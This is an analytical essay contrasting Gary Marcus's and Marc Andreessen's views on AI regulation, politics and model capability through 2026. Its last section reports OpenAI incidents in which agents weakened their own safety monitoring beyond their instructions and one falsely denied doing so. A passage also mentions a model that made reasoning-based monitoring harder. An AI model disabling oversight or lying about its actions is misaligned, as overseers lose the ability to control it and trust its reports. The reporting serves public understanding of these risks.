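In August Marcus wrote an open letter, *Dear Fei-Fei*, to the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had attacked the bill in Fortune. He told her that developers did not have to predict every use of a model, only to take reasonable precautions against a short list of grave harms. He said that companies able to spend $100 million on one model are "not exactly 'little-tech'", and asked what she would do about those harms instead. According to *Lies and deception*, Li had not disclosed in her article that a16z was an investor in her AI company. Marcus did not mention this in the letter and wrote that he was sure she had argued in good faith.

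On 15 August a committee of the state assembly weakened the bill. The Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's sponsors, recounts in *AI Safety Newsletter #40* that Anthropic had offered its support in return for changes that included dropping the perjury language and most enforcement before harm occurs. Marcus said the result broke his heart. He complained in *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law* that the state could now use the law only after something really bad had happened. He slightly overstated this, since the attorney general could still act against an imminent threat. He also worried that "reasonable care" was a weak standard for companies worth billions or trillions of dollars.

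His other complaint was that the bill was too narrow. It dealt with catastrophes but did little about discrimination, misinformation or fake pornography, and he feared that legislators would pass it and consider AI "taken care of". He still wanted Newsom to sign it. The bill protected whistleblowers, and it might make companies more careful even if the state never penalised anyone. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, had told him that developers already owed a duty of care under existing law but might not know it. Marcus also thought that if this bill failed, people would conclude that big technology companies always win and would stop trying.

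A reader commenting on Marcus's post pointed out a tension in this position. If current models are as limited as Marcus maintains, passing a law about AI catastrophes endorses the industry's own hype. Marcus could reply that a developer whose model can't do half a billion dollars of damage has little to fear from such a law. But the objection helps explain why he kept asking for laws on more ordinary harms.

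Marcus accused a16z by name of fighting the bill continuously, and said that many of the opponents' arguments rested on misrepresentation. He was right about their claims that developers would have to prove a model safe and their claims about small start-ups, but less so about the kill switch. He predicted that once the bill was law, innovation would continue and no major technology company would leave California. a16z had predicted departures, and pointed out that Apple and Meta were withholding some AI products from the European Union because of its rules. Holding back a product is a much smaller step than moving a company, though, and Wiener argued that moving would not help, because the bill would apply to anyone doing business in the state. a16z disputed this on constitutional grounds. Because the bill was vetoed, neither prediction was tested.

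### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost (Newsom, 2024). He argued that this could give people a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also thought it was wrong to impose strict standards on a large model's most basic functions without considering whether anyone was using it in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

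This partly overlaps with a16z's case, since Midha had also called computing power a poor measure of danger and wanted the law to focus on uses. But if small models can be dangerous, that supports a broader law as much as no law. Newsom rejected the view that there was "no problem here to solve", said California could not wait for a catastrophe, and thought a California-only approach might well be justified. He didn't mention perjury, the kill switch or open-source AI.

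*Lies and deception* reports that a16z had hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist. This gave the firm access to Newsom, but it is unknown whether it changed his mind. Marcus told KQED that the weakened bill had been mostly symbolic by then, and that the veto showed Silicon Valley it could "cause enormous chaos, and probably nobody's going to make them fix it". Andreessen's firm stayed in politics, but in December Martin Casado, the partner who had made the black-box claim to the Senate, said he no longer wanted to drive the conversation about AI regulation, as Brice reported in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore* (2024).

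### Little Tech and the Trump endorsement

"Little Tech" is a16z's name for start-ups, as opposed to the established giants. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, published on 5 July, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups. They repeated Andreessen's bootlegger argument about big companies, and promised to support politicians who backed Little Tech and oppose those who didn't, "regardless of party and regardless of their positions on other issues".

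Less than two weeks later, Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump. *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (Hetzner, 2024) carries a headline quotation that "the future of our business" was "literally at stake". On their own podcast, quoted at length in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), they objected to Biden's executive order on AI and to his administration's campaign against cryptocurrency, in which a16z is a very large investor. Andreessen read out the promise in Trump's platform to repeal the order and said that he and Horowitz had confirmed the policy with Trump over dinner.

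Horowitz recalled Trump telling them that "AI is very scary, but we absolutely have to win", because otherwise China would. Horowitz thought this simple view was more correct than the White House's complicated one. He compared Biden's approach to outlawing cars because somebody might one day build one that does 500 miles an hour. The comparison was unfair, since Biden's order did not outlaw AI models, but Horowitz's underlying position was that governments should wait until a danger appears before regulating it.

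The two men also complained that they had never met Biden, only senior White House officials, and that the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission had ignored at least half a dozen requests for a meeting. In the Techdirt article, Mike Masnick concludes that their real complaint was never about policy. The passages he quotes suggest otherwise, since much of the conversation is about AI and crypto rules. He is more persuasive when he points out that Andreessen sits on Meta's board, which makes it awkward for him to speak for Little Tech.

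In an interview after the election, Andreessen described Biden's treatment of companies like his as "soft totalitarianism" (Hetzner 2024, *Marc Andreessen tells Joe Rogan that Silicon Valley is split in half*). In January 2025 he told the New York Times that officials had compared AI to the areas of physics that the government once classified (discussed in Mind Matters, *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing*).

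Marcus is not known to have replied to the endorsement itself, but he wrote about the politics that followed. In a speech in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned against "excessive regulation" of AI. Marcus responded in *Everything I warned about in Taming Silicon Valley is rapidly becoming our reality*, writing that Vance had implied that any regulation at all was excessive, exactly as the big companies might have hoped. He said that, as his book had predicted, "tech oligarchs" were taking over, and governments believed too much of their hype and followed their lead too closely.

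### Money, preemption and the dispute in 2026

a16z had contributed heavily to Fairshake, a super PAC (a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) for the crypto industry. The industry spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 helping to defeat candidates who favoured regulation. John O'Farrell, a former a16z partner, argued in June 2026 that AI companies were now following the same plan, in The New York Times' *I was a V.C. Partner. We Can't Let Silicon Valley Buy Democracy*. a16z has also helped to fund an AI super PAC, Leading the Future. O'Farrell's criticism carries some weight because he knows the firm from the inside, though he too is arguing for a cause.

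One aim of the industry's campaign is preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws such as SB 1047. Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025. Public Notice's *The tech industry will come to regret its embrace of Trump* reports that the order names David Sacks, the venture capitalist Trump had made his adviser on AI and crypto, at least six times. It also cites a New York Times count of at least 449 stakes that Sacks held in companies with ties to AI.

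Marcus agrees with part of the argument for preemption. In his August 2024 post on SB 1047, he wrote that "a messy state-by-state patchwork" could stifle AI development and that nobody should want one. He called for a comprehensive federal law instead. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether states should lose their own rules before Washington has set federal ones.

In June 2026 Trump's AI policy changed in a way that fit neither man's account. His administration placed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after someone found a way around their safeguards, and Anthropic shut off access to them. Masnick (2026) accused the venture capitalists who had backed Trump of cheering on what they had said Biden would do. The same month Trump signed an executive order giving the federal government a say over frontier models, the most capable ones. The accelerationists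 who had helped elect Trump use "decel" for someone who wants to slow AI down, and 404 Media applied the word to him in its headline, *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*.

Andreessen had endorsed Trump because he expected the government to leave AI developers alone. Marcus had expected little or no regulation. He was wrong about the most powerful models, but export controls do nothing about the discrimination and deepfakes he had wanted laws to address.

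Some readers took a post Andreessen wrote on 26 June as regret about Trump, and others as an attack on Anthropic's Dario Amodei, so it is poor evidence that he had changed his mind. Marcus has no known response to the post, but he did reply to Sacks that month, saying that concern about AI is bipartisan. The history of SB 1047 supports him in an unexpected way, because opposition to the bill was bipartisan too. Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress opposed it even though it was a Democratic state senator's bill, and two years later a Republican administration imposed the controls on Anthropic.

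## Are large language models dangerous, overhyped or both?

Large language models can be both dangerous and overhyped, because how capable they are and how much harm they do are separate questions. Andreessen thinks they are very capable and will do little harm. Marcus thinks they are less capable than their makers say and already do a lot of harm. Evidence from late 2026 shows that the models have improved much faster than Marcus led his readers to expect, though his claims about their reliability have been more accurate. The evidence also goes against Andreessen's assurance that a program without wants poses no threat.

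### Does Marcus contradict himself?

Some of Marcus's critics think chatbots can't be both as poor as he says and dangerous. He answered in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) that current machines are a problem because they are "too unreliable", not because they are "too smart", and that people are giving them more and more power anyway. A month later, in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (Marcus, 2026), he compared AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, to cars with defective brakes, which are dangerous because they are faulty.

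This reply works well for harm that comes from misplaced trust. OpenAI says that more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about their health every day. If 1% of them got a dangerously wrong answer, that would be more than 400,000 people a day. The reply works less well for some of the catastrophes Marcus fears, such as AI-generated pathogens and hacks that destroy critical infrastructure, because these require a model that is good at biology or breaking into computers.

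A model needn't be reliable to be dangerous. A hacker can use one that usually fails, because one success in a thousand tries is enough, whereas a hospital needs the right answer for every patient. This argument would help Marcus's case, but he would have to concede that the models are powerful. He more or less does, since he has for years likened them to bulls in a china shop.

Marcus's view of the risk that AI will cause human extinction has changed little. In 2024 he mocked the idea that the AI systems of the time were about to kill everyone, and in September 2026 he still thought humans were too widespread, varied and resilient for machines to wipe out. He wrote that "my p(doom) is low; my p(dystopia) is high", where p(doom) is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity.

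In 2024 Marcus wanted laws, but now he wants a public boycott and a pause in building, or at least deploying, these models until developers can make them trustworthy. He also takes the laboratories' warnings more seriously than when he attributed them to marketing. In his post calling for the boycott, he quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Marcus himself thinks extinction is unlikely, and his argument relies mainly on Hubinger's other admission, that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for keeping a superintelligent AI aligned with human values.

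Five days earlier, he had written in *Pause OpenAI, now* (Marcus, 2026) that he was scared of OpenAI, which he considers irresponsible, and not of imminent AGI. One of his reasons was that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, made it harder to monitor an AI by reading its written reasoning, a safeguard Neel Nanda had called convenient but fragile.

### Marcus's technical case

Marcus's oldest complaint about neural networks is that they generalise poorly. They do well on problems like those in their training data but can fail on ones that look only slightly different to a person. A network trained on short sums may go wrong on long ones, whereas a calculator applies the same rule to numbers of any length. Hallucination has a related cause, since a model that has learned which words usually follow others will produce a plausible sentence whether or not it is true.

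Marcus also argues that making the models bigger helps less than it used to. Many people in the industry expected that more data and computing power would eventually lead to AGI. In Hoffmann's interview *Not on the Best Path*, Marcus says that LLMs have reached a "point of diminishing returns". In an article for Fortune (2025), he recalled how Altman and LeCun had ridiculed the idea that progress would hit a wall, and argued that scaling alone had failed to produce AGI. Andreessen was one of the first people he cited in support. Marcus took his remarks in early November 2024 as a sign from inside the industry that progress might be stalling. Eighteen months later, Andreessen was saying that AGI had already arrived.

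Marcus favours neurosymbolic AI, which joins neural networks to explicit rules, logic or code, as an alternative to large language models. In one newsletter post, he suggested that such hybrids, which nobody had yet developed, might prove vastly more valuable than current models. He accepts that AI could one day be a trillion-dollar annual market.

In the boycott post he makes a slightly different argument, for deterministic AI, which always gives the same output for the same input. He points out, correctly, that no route planner has ever unexpectedly hacked a website, but route planners can't do much besides plan routes. A deterministic system can also be unreliable. Developers can set an LLM to choose the likeliest next word every time, which makes its answers, including its mistakes, nearly repeatable. An independent check on whether an answer is right would help.

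### "Never hallucinate"

In May 2026 Andreessen posted on X his custom prompt for AI chatbots, the standing instructions that the model receives with his questions. In it, Futurism reported, he tells the model that it is "a world class expert in all domains" and as smart as the smartest people in the world. He also tells it to "never hallucinate or make anything up" and to double-check every fact.

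Most of the mockery was about the prompt's instruction never to hallucinate, and Marcus joined in. The Next Web's *Marc Andreessen says ChatGPT beats 99% of doctors. The evidence says no* (2026) quotes Marcus as calling it "Hilarious (and maybe a little bit scary)" that Andreessen still had not learned how these models work. RoboRhythms' *Marc Andreessen’s AI Super Prompt Misses What’s Actually Wrong* quotes Marcus's post as beginning "It's funny" instead. The original post has not been found, so his exact words are uncertain. Andreessen is not known to have replied.

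A language model treats an instruction as more text to continue from. The instruction changes which continuations are likely, so it can make the model blunter, more cautious and more likely to answer "I don't know". It can also prompt a model with a search tool to look things up. But it can't supply a fact the model never learned, and it can't trigger a fact check, because the model has no separate "truth check", as RoboRhythms explains.

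Telling a model to check its work helps only up to a point. 4gravitons' blog post *Make No Mistakes* (2026) compares this to proofreading one's own exercises for a language class. A student who misses an error on the first reading may well miss it on the second, and too much checking leads the student to "correct" things that were right.

Marcus was right about that line, but much of the prompt was sensible. Defector, whose writer thought Andreessen had something like AI psychosis, printed a later part in which Andreessen asks the model to omit praise, give the strongest counterargument first, and make estimates without reference to his own. He also asks it to state its confidence, with "unknown" as an option. The stated confidence is also generated text and may be wrong, but Andreessen presumably doesn't believe his order made the model infallible, since he allows it to answer "unknown".

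### AGI and "Doctor ChatGPT"

Andreessen made his boldest recent claims on Joe Rogan's podcast, in an episode that a16z posted on 20 May 2026 as *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026). The press reported them in June. His personal assessment of AGI was "We crossed that about 3 months ago", which Hale (2026) used as a headline. ForkLog's *Bots Manage Bots* reports that he was thinking of models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6, and that he cited no scientific definition of AGI or industry consensus.

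It is also in tension with his belief that AI will expand human capability rather than replace it, as reported in a16z's summary of a June interview, *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (Malice and Andreessen, 2026). An AI that can do most of what a person can do could replace that person wherever it costs less. If AGI is already here, his reassurance about jobs depends heavily on his argument from comparative advantage.

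Andreessen's medical claim changed as it spread. He told Rogan that "99% of the time" the AI's answer was better than he would get from "basically almost any expert". According to The Next Web, the New York Post turned this into the claim that "Doctor ChatGPT" is better than 99% of human doctors. Andreessen was describing how good the answers to his own questions seemed to him. His impression is poor evidence about medicine, because patients often can't tell a good answer from a bad one given confidently.

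The Next Web cites two studies against the claim. In 2024 researchers had doctors and ChatGPT-4 answer 100 real patient questions. Patients found the chatbot more empathetic and useful, but specialists flagged 15 of its answers as potentially harmful. In February 2026 a team led by the urologist Ashwin Ramaswamy reported testing ChatGPT Health on 60 clinical scenarios. ChatGPT Health failed to send 51.6% of the emergencies to the emergency room, including a patient going into respiratory failure.

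Neither result shows where ChatGPT would rank among doctors. The first concerns a model long out of date by 2026, and the second would need to be compared with how doctors did on the same scenarios. But it's hard to believe that 99% of doctors would miss more than half the emergencies. Andreessen offered no data, and his firm has invested in health-AI companies including Hippocratic AI, Ambience Healthcare and Abridge.

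### The Riemann proof and paid work

On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes him as saying he discovered it "working with Claude", the company's AI. The proof is in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, and it is correct.

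Marcus responded two days later in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026). He called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but gave reasons not to read too much into it. Alpöge had guided the work for months. The proof ran to 250,000 pages and relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had spent years building. Mathematicians had so far drawn no general lessons from the proof. Marcus compared the result to Deep Blue's victory at chess, an astonishing feat that didn't generalise to much else.

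His complaint about length was out of date within days. By 26 November Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196*. Alpöge did guide Claude, but in an earlier post by Mowshowitz on the proof, he says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The comparison with Deep Blue is weak because Deep Blue could only play chess, while people use Claude for many kinds of work besides proofs.

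The point about Lean is better, but it raises the question of whether Marcus counts Claude as an LLM or as a hybrid. He calls Lean "symbolic AI" and gives it much of the credit, though he doesn't use the word "neurosymbolic". Lean mainly checks steps that a person or another program has written. In September, however, he had described the dangerous kind of AI as anything built on a core of LLMs, which includes Claude. Either the combination counts as a hybrid when it succeeds, in which case the companies he criticises are already building the kind of system he recommends, or it counts as an LLM, in which case an LLM has helped to settle one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

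Marcus can be read as consistent. An LLM produces many ideas, some of them wrong, and Lean rejects every step that doesn't follow, so the two together are reliable where the LLM alone would not be. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that methods of this kind would help mathematics more than other fields. An agent on the open internet has no equivalent of Lean. On this view, reliability depends on a sound check, which usually doesn't exist for a medical question or a business plan.

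But the models have also improved quickly where there is no such check. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. That is very hard to reconcile with diminishing returns. Marcus could say that the gains came from better training methods and tools rather than size. That may defend his narrow claim about scaling, but not the broader belief that AFP attributed to him in The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025), that generative AI is too flawed to be transformative.

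The same index counts somewhat against Andreessen. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released more than three months after the Rogan episode, scored about 21%, so the models he had in mind in May were probably far from matching professionals on most projects. But no single professional could do most of the projects either, because they come from many different trades. How much the score weakens his claim depends on whether AGI has to match one person or a whole workforce.

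### Reliability, productivity and profit

Marcus's complaint about reliability has held up better than his doubts about capability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but the average fell to 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Most of the wrong answers came from errors of visual perception. Kelly and colleagues deliberately built the test from questions that some model had already got wrong, so it doesn't measure the error rate in ordinary use.

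Small error rates matter more for agents than for chatbots. If an agent had a 97% chance of getting each step right and never caught its own mistakes, it would complete a 20-step task without an error only a little more than half the time. This helps explain how a model can assist with a historic proof and still be a poor choice to run a payroll unsupervised.

Clear economic benefits have also been slow to appear. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (Marcus, 2026), Marcus cites a similar judgement by Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo Global Management. Marcus also lists harms, including deepfake pornography, phishing, disinformation, surveillance and a wave of hacking that October, and says it is "not hard" to argue that generative AI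 has been a net detriment. He admits that the effects on jobs have been milder than some people expected, and that friends of his have got a lot out of the technology, mainly for coding. But he doesn't estimate the size of any of these harms or benefits. Productivity figures also lag behind the technology, so they don't yet reflect much of the effect of models that came out in November.

Marcus's financial case goes back to August 2023, when he asked whether generative AI might turn out to be a dud. He argued that because all the companies were using similar methods and data, OpenAI would lose its lead, prices would fall and profits would be hard to make. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026), published on 13 November, he says this happened. He reports that Nvidia's shares had fallen 29% in six months and that shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, had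 fallen 54%. To him this looked like a bubble popping, though he admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he had expected.

The timing of the fall is weak evidence for Marcus's theory. He links it to the midterm elections and to the scandal over which Jensen Huang had just lost his job as Nvidia's chief executive, neither of which shows that LLMs are unprofitable. Huang was back in the job ten days after Marcus's post. Marcus also says nobody would be surprised if AI-written code had caused a recent Microsoft outage, but this is a guess.

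Marcus's basic argument about competition is sounder, but it doesn't count against Andreessen's main thesis. If companies compete so hard that they make no money, their customers get AI cheaply. Andreessen holds that the creators of a technology keep very little of its value, so AI could disappoint its investors, including his firm, and still do the world a lot of good. Many internet companies failed after 2000, but people kept using the internet.

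### Agents that exceed their instructions

Since Andreessen compared AI to a toaster in 2023, OpenAI has disclosed many cases in which its own agents misbehaved. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* reports 19 by mid-October 2026. Earlier that month, Altman had said that more would follow, though none as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

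These cases don't show that an agent wants anything, so Andreessen may still be right that AI has no will of its own. But they suggest that an agent can act against its owner's wishes simply by pursuing the task its owner gave it. Andreessen is not known to have commented on these incidents. In the June interview he attributed common fears of technology to a misunderstanding of how innovation creates opportunity, which addresses jobs and growth rather than incidents like these.

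Marcus was fairly calm about the agents at first. After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, he told readers that it happened during a training exercise with some guardrails off, and that good security practice could probably have prevented it. On 10 October, after The New York Times reported similar trouble at Anthropic, he called for companies to withdraw all open-ended agents with internet access until they could fix them. He blames the agents' unreliability rather than their intelligence. That explains why an agent might misread a routine instruction, but it explains less well why the agent would go on to weaken the monitoring and deny having done so, which takes some ability.
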